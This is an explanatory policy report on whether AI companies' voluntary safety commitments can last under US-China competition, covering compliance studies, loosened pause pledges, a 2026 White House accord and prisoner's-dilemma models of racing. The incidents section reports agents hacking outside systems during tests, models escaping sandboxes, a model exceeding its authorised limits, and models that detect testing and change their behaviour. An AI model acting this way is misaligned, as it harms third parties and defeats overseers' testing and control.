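# Can AI companies' self-regulation produce lasting safeguards while great powers compete?

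## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Self-regulation in artificial intelligence (AI) means that the companies building AI systems write their own safety rules, apply them and check the results. On 29 September 2026, US President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord of this kind at the White House. The companies promised internal safety controls, outside audits and board oversight. Jensen Huang signed for the chip designer Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, alongside Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". The same day, he described AI as a race between the United States and China with no "second place", according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

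China's president, Xi Jinping, prefers to talk about cooperation, and said in July that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". But he has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of states, which would give developing countries an alternative to Western systems, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). This proposal is a bid for influence too. Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Bessent also said that Washington would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, as Rediff reported in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

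This report asks whether safety rules that AI companies write and enforce for themselves can last while the United States, China and other powers compete, and whether rules made by democratic institutions would last longer. Competition makes safety promises harder to keep. A company that holds back a model to test it gives its competitors time, and a government that expects the AI race to have one winner has a reason to dislike the delay. A poor record for company promises would not show that democratic rules would last longer, because legislators can fear falling behind as much as executives do. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, attributes the scarcity of new AI laws outside the European Union (EU) partly to states' fear of losing a competitive advantage.

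In this report, a frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no law requires it to keep.

### Techno-liberal self-regulation

Techno-liberal self-regulation means that technology companies write, apply and check their own safety rules, based on the belief that markets, expertise and reputation restrain them better than the state would. An executive may write such rules without holding that belief, simply because no law exists yet. The September accord comes close to the belief. *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, from IANS, quotes a passage in which the signatories hold each company responsible for the safety of what it builds and for earning the trust of its customers and the wider public. The need to earn that trust is supposed to restrain companies as a regulator's penalty would elsewhere.

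The term "technoliberalism" has no settled meaning. In 2009 Thomas Malaby, an anthropologist who studied the company behind the virtual world Second Life, contrasted it with neoliberal thought. He argued that neoliberals treat the market as a natural growth, while technoliberals think people can design such complex systems whole. Adam Fish, in *Technoliberalism and the End of Participatory Culture in the United States* (2017), used the word for a belief that networked technology can ease the tension between free markets and social welfare. Other writers apply it to a political programme with strongly enforced market rules and heavier duties for large companies, which is close to the opposite of leaving companies to police themselves. Only two ideas from this literature apply here: confidence in technical expertise and suspicion of control from above.

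"The Californian Ideology" (1995), an essay by Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, media theorists at the University of Westminster in London, traces Silicon Valley's suspicion of government to a mix of the counterculture's dislike of authority and the entrepreneur's dislike of the state. They argued that this mix produced a faith that networks would spread freedom and wealth while older power structures withered. Louis Rossetto, the publisher of *Wired* magazine, replied that the essay showed "profound ignorance of economics", and that Europe's state-backed technology projects had almost all been disasters. People still argue for self-regulation on similar grounds, saying that officials direct technology worse than the people who build it. The historian Kazys Varnelis argued instead that Silicon Valley had grown on defence funding and government subsidies, so its independence from the state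 was partly a myth. His point is relevant to AI companies that now describe their work as a matter of national strength.

In *Digital Empires* (2023), Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, shifted the discussion from an industry's outlook to government policy. She contrasted the market-driven model of regulation in the United States with China's state-driven model and the EU's rights-driven one. In her account, each state chooses whether to leave companies to restrain themselves, and rival states have chosen differently.

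The labels describe tendencies, and each has exceptions. The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse notes in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that the United States has federal laws on health data, credit reporting and children's data that restrain some uses of AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* raises the deeper objection that the most important divide may be between public and private power rather than between East and West. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine learning models that Stanford University's AI Index had tracked by 2022. If that objection is right, every government faces much the same problem with its own companies, whichever of Bradford's models it follows.

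### Democratic institutional settlement

The contrasting term adapts the principle of institutional settlement, an idea from American legal theory. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, who taught at Harvard Law School, set it out in *The Legal Process*, course materials they circulated in 1958. They reasoned that people who live together will always disagree about what the rules should be, but depend on one another too much to leave every disagreement open. People therefore set up procedures for settling disputes. A decision properly reached through those procedures binds the whole society, including the people who argued against it, until someone properly changes it.

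A democratic institutional settlement is a rule that legislatures, agencies or courts reach through accepted public procedures, and that binds everyone until the same kind of procedure changes it. A company policy binds only the company, whose board can drop it at its next meeting. China has enacted extensive digital law, including a Cybersecurity Law in 2017 and a Data Security Law in 2021, but Risse argues that the Communist Party's requirements override these laws' protections whenever the two conflict. Such laws are public rules but not democratic settlements, though they may still last a long time.

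Critics of Hart and Sacks have objected that due procedure can produce unjust law, with racial segregation in 1950s America as the obvious case. For the present question, the words "until duly changed" matter more, because they allow safeguards to be removed by proper procedure. If a legislature votes properly to repeal a safety law because a foreign rival has no such law, it has honoured the principle of institutional settlement, and the safeguard is gone. Similarly, President Joe Biden issued an order in October 2023 requiring developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the federal government, and Trump rescinded it within days of returning to office in January 2025. A statute is harder to remove than an executive order, because repeal takes votes in both houses of Congress, while a new president can cancel a predecessor's order alone. Legislators can also weaken a statute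 by delay or amendment.

In co-regulation, private bodies write or check rules under a public authority that can enforce them. A public backstop is a state authority that can step in and punish when self-regulation fails. Trump implied that a backstop already exists when he said that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI" (quoted in an earlier version of the Associated Press story *Trump Says Top Tech Firms Have Signed Accord to 'Self-Police' AI Development*, 2026). Those agencies can pursue a company that breaks existing law. The accord itself, however, is not legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

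### Four tests of durability

A durable safeguard is a safety rule that stays in force when it becomes burdensome, when a rival drops it, and when company or government leaders change. It also applies to those who never agreed to it. A hypothetical case shows how these four tests differ. Company A adopts a single rule that it will not release a new model until outside testers have spent thirty days trying and failing to make the model break into computer networks.

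The first test is whether the company keeps the rule when doing so becomes expensive. In the early days Company A leads its market, and a month's delay loses it perhaps $5 million in sales. Two years later a month's delay loses it $500 million, and the testers have just found a fault that will take four months to repair. The rule passes if the company still waits. Its compliance when delays cost little is poor evidence of what it will do now. The rule can also fail without any change to its wording, for instance if managers decide that an upgraded model is not really "new".

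Now suppose that a competitor, Company B, adopted the same rule but drops it to release its model a month earlier. This is defection, which means dropping an agreed restraint to gain an advantage over those who keep it. Company A loses customers, and its reason for waiting also weakens because the public already has B's untested model. Even an executive who cares about safety might conclude that the delay no longer protects anyone. Verification, in which outsiders check that a party does what it promised, matters because without it A may suspect a defection that never happened and abandon its own rule.

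Leaders change too. If the founder of Company A retires, the new chief executive never made the promise and has a board to please. A real case came soon after the September accord, when NVIDIA announced on 12 November that Huang, one of the six signatories, had resigned. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the company still took part in a 3 December meeting with administration officials, which set dates for appointing auditors and convening board committees. This is only weak evidence that the promise survived Huang's departure, since the earliest of those dates was 31 December. Governments change as well, and Trump's party suffered losses in the November 2026 midterm elections, as The Straits Times noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

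Reach is the hardest of the four for a voluntary rule to achieve. Company C never signed anything, so A's thirty days of testing have no effect on the model that C releases. If C publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run or alter, C cannot recall it, even if it later promises to follow the rule. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign, and none of the signatories leads a Chinese company. A national law would reach every developer that the state can fine or shut out of its market, but many foreign developers would remain beyond it. International arrangements also have gaps. According to *Silicon Sovereigns*, a United Nations advisory body examined some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI and found that seven wealthy countries were party to all of them, while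 more than a hundred states were party to none.

A rule's durability differs from its merit. A useless rule can last for decades, and Company A would be right to replace its thirty-day test if researchers found a better one. That change would not count as a failure of durability if the new rule protected people at least as well. But a company under commercial pressure will also say that it has found something better, so the later sections need to cover what a revised rule still requires and what was happening in the market when the company revised it.

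### The actors and their positions

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Risse lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta on the American side and Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei on the Chinese side. xAI, now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, is also American, and DeepSeek, which develops open-weight models, is also Chinese. In the United States, individual states pass their own AI laws. Congress can override them by preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, so a weak federal law could leave fewer safeguards than having no federal law. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and has the most developed body of digital law, but few frontier developers are based there.

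Risse argues that regulation that serves human rights needs the practical capacity to enforce rules, control over the technology and a real commitment to rights, and that none of the three blocs has all of these. Other countries must decide how to position themselves among the blocs, and every choice has drawbacks. Middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan and India have markets and expertise but less influence than the United States or China. How much they can do depends partly on whether the world is bipolar, with two powers strong enough to shape the rules, or multipolar, with three or more.

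Self-regulation has supporters in government as well as in companies, and the Trump administration is among its strongest advocates. Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In Shenzhen, Trump said that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Among the executives, Huang and Zuckerberg played down the fear of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

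Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself could reduce the harm. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, was more sympathetic to the accord. He saw it as balancing regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, which in his view includes work on making models safer.

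Several company heads also want legislation. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both pushed for government guardrails, according to The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Amodei also signed the accord, as did Altman's company. The two positions are compatible, because a developer that already pays for outside testing gains if the law makes its rivals pay for it too. It may also gain if complying with the law is expensive enough to keep smaller rivals out, so a company's request for regulation needs the same scrutiny as its promise to regulate itself.

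## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

AI companies have kept some of their safety promises and neglected others, and two leading companies have loosened their rules. Companies made the first of their main promises to the White House in 2023 and another set at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Individual companies also wrote their own safety frameworks, and six companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026. The 2023 commitments have the most detailed public record.

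### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to accept eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September. Apple signed in July 2024. The White House announced this in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), a fact sheet that also covered new federal guidelines on preventing the misuse of AI models.

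The companies promised to "red-team" their models, which means attacking them to find their faults, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect their model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model, and to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. They would label AI-made audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study the risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as climate change and cancer. They said they intended to do all this until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

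The July text applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. On a strict reading, a company that never built a stronger model had very few obligations.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words, and scored the 16 companies on each. A company earned a point if its documents published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. For example, to earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Two researchers scored all 480 items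 separately and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole group settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53.3%, or about 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

The averages for each commitment varied more widely:

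| Commitment | Average score | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% | Eight companies make no such models and passed by default |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 companies described their models' capabilities |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
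| Test models by red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic tested for every type of risk named in the commitment |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report faults | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The paper gives two average scores for protecting model weights, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results section. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which scores zero in the text and full marks in a chart. Palantir's overall score of 36.7% is consistent only with the zero, so 17% is probably the right average. By either figure, companies kept this promise worse than any other.

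Labelling looks like the best-kept promise, but the 92% average overstates how well the companies did. The eight that make audio or image models averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment, though Apple, one of the eight, scored zero. Many of the eight follow a shared industry standard for marking where content came from, and six sit on its steering committee.

Companies did well where keeping a promise also served their business. Every company published a description of a model's capabilities, which helps to sell it. Fewer than half published the results of their safety evaluations, which might put customers off. This fits the view that markets restrain companies, but only where customers reward restraint. Commercial interest would not explain every result, since a bounty for outsiders who find faults is cheap and good publicity, yet half the companies showed no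 sign of offering one for their AI systems.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The forum has published technical reports to help its members meet their commitments, so membership may have made them more careful. It is just as possible that companies already doing this work were the ones that joined. The first seven companies to sign the commitments also scored higher, averaging 69.0% against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better from the start.

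### What public evidence cannot show

A score of zero means the researchers found no published evidence, which is different from finding a broken promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well but say nothing, because a detailed description would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this point but reply that each indicator on weight security was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without harming themselves. Some scores are also low because the promise did not fit the company well, since several signatories mostly do not develop models and had few weights to protect.

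The points that companies did earn are also uncertain, because they rest on the companies' own accounts. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers did reject some claims, including Salesforce's claim that it rewarded outsiders who found AI faults, because the company did not specify that its reward programme covered its AI systems.

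The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because several companies were already testing their models before July 2023 and there is no comparison group of similar companies that made no promises. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found more progress on red-teaming and labelling than on sharing information and reporting to the public. Her findings largely agree with the later scores, but she also had to rely on what companies chose to tell her.

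The study's main limitation for judging durability is that it scores companies on a single date, 17 months after the first signatures, when the administration that had obtained the promises was still in office. The Trump administration later rescinded Biden's order on AI but left the companies' commitments alone, so they have formally survived a change of government. Because the study ends in 2024, it can't show whether the companies still follow them.

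### The Seoul commitments and the companies' own frameworks

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nine of them were not among the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments in 2023. These nine included xAI, which did not sign at all that year, and several companies from outside the United States: Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The Seoul commitments therefore had a broader reach than the White House ones, though most Chinese developers did not sign.

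They were also stricter than the 2023 commitments in including a condition for stopping. Each company promised to define in advance how much risk would be intolerable, and to publish a framework explaining how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not keep the risk below that level, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company set its own limit, and the signatories gave no outside body the power to decide whether a company had crossed it.

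The companies had promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later counted twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and not all of the twelve had signed in Seoul in 2024. So some signatories published theirs late or not at all. The published frameworks are more specific than the 2023 commitments. They typically list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describe the protections that a model with each ability would need.

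Detailed promises make it easier to see when a company changes its mind. If a company promises to stop training under stated conditions and those conditions are met, it has to either stop or rewrite the promise in public. With a vague promise to "advance safety research", it can do almost anything and claim to have kept its word.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their rules

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The policy called for stronger protections as the company's models became more capable. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their abilities grew faster than its protections improved. This was probably the best-known safety promise in the industry.

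Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause even if competitors did not. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would now delay development for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic now instead publishes risk reports on its models and a set of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

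OpenAI had prepared for the same situation a year earlier. In its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm first that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasoned that its safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous system is available elsewhere without any.

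Both companies have a reasonable point about what one developer can achieve alone. A rule that a company will follow also has some merit. If Anthropic's executives had already decided not to stop while rivals continued, the old pledge gave the public false comfort, and rewriting it was more honest than ignoring it. Regular risk reports may also give outsiders more information than a pledge that Anthropic might never have had to honour.

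However, the revised rules are weaker safeguards against competitive pressure. Anthropic's pledge to pause no longer applies when it has close rivals, which is when the pledge mattered most. OpenAI's clause lets it relax its safeguards if a rival abandons its own, although the conditions limit how far it can go. If several developers adopted similar clauses, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met most of its conditions. An outsider could check that it had made a public announcement, but could not easily check its estimate of the overall risk.

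These changes also weaken the Seoul commitments, which both companies signed. Signatories promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not control, but that promise means little once a company gives up its own rule for when to stop. A breach would still be hard to prove, because each signatory set its own threshold and can revise it.

Neither company needed anyone's permission to make these changes. The text of Anthropic's rules had lasted less than three years, and both companies said they loosened their rules because of what competitors might do.

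### The incidents and pauses of summer 2026

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, which are AI models that can take actions on computers by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. More cases of agents hacking outside systems had emerged by early August, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. According to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta has also disclosed an incident.

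These incidents are serious evidence against self-policing because they happened during testing. Testing models for cyber abilities was the first of the 2023 commitments, and OpenAI and Anthropic scored highest on it. They kept that promise, but the tests harmed people outside the companies. The commitments required companies to test for dangerous abilities but did not cover how to test safely.

OpenAI was also slow to notice. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Some of Anthropic's incidents dated back to April, but the company did not disclose them until the end of July.

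Managers may also ignore safety warnings from their own staff. *The New York Times* reported on 29 September that senior managers at OpenAI had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started to break into other organisations' systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the report is accurate, more testing would not have fixed the problem, because staff had already seen the danger and managers did not act on their warnings.

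The companies' response is the best evidence on the other side. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It also said it would rewrite its safety rules, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

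At the end of September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. This may be the strongest single case for self-regulation, because OpenAI found the fault itself and withheld the model while its rivals went on competing.

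The decision is more impressive given the money involved. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. But OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive, since investors might not pay that price for a company whose products keep breaking into other people's computers. Supporters of self-regulation could fairly answer that reputation is meant to work this way, and that a company's motive matters less than what it does.

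Better reasons for caution are that the pauses came after the harm and that each company decided for itself what to pause and for how long. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, which is too short to show what the company would do if safety required it to wait a year while a rival took its customers. OpenAI also kept competing. On 29 September, only days into its wider pause, it launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent in everyday life. It had begun to release GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so when it shelved the next version, it gave up an upgrade but kept its main business running.

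Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in February 2026, but paused some of its training in August anyway. Its leaders were evidently willing to stop without a rule requiring it, which reflects well on their judgement that year. But the pause is little evidence of what different leaders would do, or the same leaders in a closer race, and a durable safeguard has to work in both situations.

The public knows about most of these incidents because the companies reported them, and they deserve credit for that. But a record that depends on companies' own reports is incomplete. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have had no incidents, missed them, or kept them quiet.

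### The White House Accord of September 2026

The Trump administration had tried a voluntary approach before the September accord. In June 2026, apparently in response to the cybersecurity risks of the newest models, the president ordered a voluntary system under which the government would examine frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In early August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the rules. But Nolan reported that the government kept the rulebook private and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Because the rules are private, outsiders cannot check whether companies follow them.

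The accord at least has a public text. Trump published it on his social network, Truth Social, as one page of commitments and one of signatures. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its main passages, under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The six companies agreed to set up what the text calls "four layers of controls and audits":

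1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the danger that models will "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
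4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways. It applies to a small group of companies that mostly build frontier models, whereas the Biden administration asked much the same of Apple and Palantir as it did of OpenAI. Its passage about hacking responds directly to the summer's incidents. Outside audits and a board committee could also help with the problem *The New York Times* described, since warnings that managers ignore would have another way to reach the directors.

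The accord, however, sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding", but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The September text set no deadline for any of the four layers. It also established no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor and two audits may not measure the same thing.

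Two other omissions have received less attention. First, none of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, so the public could end up depending on the companies' own accounts again. For this reason, Wang and colleagues had urged that future commitments include regular public reports. Second, although companies must fix the problems they find, they have not promised to withhold a model until they have done so. The accord demands less on this point than the Seoul commitments did two years earlier.

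Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: outsiders can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. The accord provides for all three mainly inside the company. The auditor observes and the board committee demands explanations, but the committee answers to the company it is meant to restrain. This is still a real form of control, because independent directors can dismiss a chief executive. However, they also have a duty to shareholders, who may lose money from a delay.

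Rost also notes that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. If so, even an honest auditor might pass a model that behaves differently once it is in use. He compared six ways of governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to the EU's AI Act, and considers voluntary commitments by frontier companies the weakest in design. He includes them because in practice they govern the most capable systems. His ratings are one person's judgement, and he says other analysts could reach different conclusions on borderline cases.

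The signatories and the administration disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, which Basu read as treating the job as done. The accord's text supports either reading, because it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but also that the companies will carry out the measures whether or not a law requires it.

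Progress since then has been slow. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). It is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. On 3 December, officials and the six companies met and set the dates missing from the September text.

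By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor, and the companies are to announce a process for putting their internal controls in place. Those controls should meet "minimum internal standards" by 31 January 2027. The White House also said each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to Reuters.

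The dates make the accord easier to test, because anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But some of the wording is loose. The companies have to announce a process by the end of December, but working controls are due only later. A company that "aims" to hold a board meeting can skip it without breaking its promise. "Minimum internal standards" could mean almost anything until someone publishes them, and the government has announced no consequence for missing a date.

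## Why would a company keep a costly safeguard when its rivals do not?

Anthropic and OpenAI both pointed to their rivals when they loosened their safety rules. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains why a company might loosen its rules even if everyone who runs it cares about safety. It also helps identify when the company would keep them.

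### A game between two companies

In the earlier example, Company A and Company B each test a new model for a month before releasing it. Each can keep this safeguard or drop it, and neither knows in advance what the other will do. The payoffs below measure how well each company does overall, including its profits and its share of any harm.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the safeguard** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
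| **A drops it** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B keeps the safeguard, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by dropping it. If B drops the safeguard, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by dropping it. A therefore does better by dropping the safeguard whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both drop it and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept it.

Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied it to the leading developers. They might all be safer if they slowed down together, but any developer that slows down alone risks losing to the others.

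The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. An executive who thinks that two careless companies would probably cause a catastrophe might consider that outcome worse than being the only careful company. For that executive, the last payoff is below 0, so A should keep its safeguard even after B has dropped its own. People therefore disagree about racing partly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

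### How repetition can sustain cooperation

Developers release one model after another, so a company that drops a safeguard has to consider how its rival will respond. Suppose each company keeps the safeguard until the other drops it, and from then on never keeps it again. Four symbols are enough to show when this threat works:

- T, the temptation, is what a company gets by dropping the safeguard alone. Here it is 5.
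- R, the reward, is what each gets when both keep it. Here it is 3.
- P, the punishment, is what each gets when both drop it. Here it is 1.
- δ (delta), the discount factor, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 next round is worth 2.7 now.

A company that always keeps the safeguard gets R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, or R/(1 − δ) in total. A company that drops it gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the safeguard is at least as good when

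R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Cooperation can last if each company values the next round at least half as much as this one. Even then, cooperation is not guaranteed, because two companies that expect each other to drop the safeguard can both drop it at the start and never have a reason to restore it.

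The result also depends on conditions that AI companies may not meet. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, lists patient players, endless repetition and perfectly observable actions, and argues that AI development does not meet these conditions. Endless repetition matters because companies that know which round is last have no reason to keep the safeguard in any round. If both knew that round ten was the last, neither would fear retaliation afterwards, so both would drop the safeguard in that round. Nothing they did in round nine could change that, so they would drop it in round nine too, and so on back to the first round.

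Poor observation does less damage but still makes cooperation harder. If B takes two rounds to discover that A has dropped its safeguard, A collects the 5 twice before any punishment. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.71. If discovery takes three rounds, δ must be at least 0.79. Outside verification that shortens the delay therefore lets less patient companies cooperate.

### What happens near the end of a race

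Competition in AI may not last indefinitely. Some executives expect one developer to eventually pull so far ahead that nobody can catch up. Rivals would then have no way to punish it for having dropped a safeguard.

Suppose both companies have a discount factor of 0.9, and in each round there is a 40% chance that someone wins outright. There is then a 60% chance that the race continues to the next round, so the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, just above the 0.5 required for cooperation. Keeping the safeguard is worth about 6.5 and dropping it about 6.2. If the chance of an outright win rises to 50%, the effective factor falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Dropping the safeguard is then worth about 5.8 and keeping it only about 5.5, so cooperation fails.

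Cooperation fails once the chance per round exceeds 44%, or 21% if companies need two rounds to detect cheating. These figures assume that dropping the safeguard does not affect who wins. If dropping it improves a company's chances of winning, the temptation is larger and cooperation fails at a lower chance per round.

Executives' beliefs about whether one company can win outright affect their decision to keep a costly safeguard, even if those beliefs are wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI, is starting to happen across the industry. An executive who expects this to give one company a permanent lead has less reason to keep a costly promise, just when the systems are becoming more dangerous. But Axios reported that American developers fear Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap.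 If followers can catch up so easily, an outright win is unlikely, and companies should expect to compete with each other for many more rounds.

### Racing to the Precipice

In the repeated game, a company either has a safeguard or lacks it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead models how much safety a team would give up to win a single race.

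In their model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so a team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

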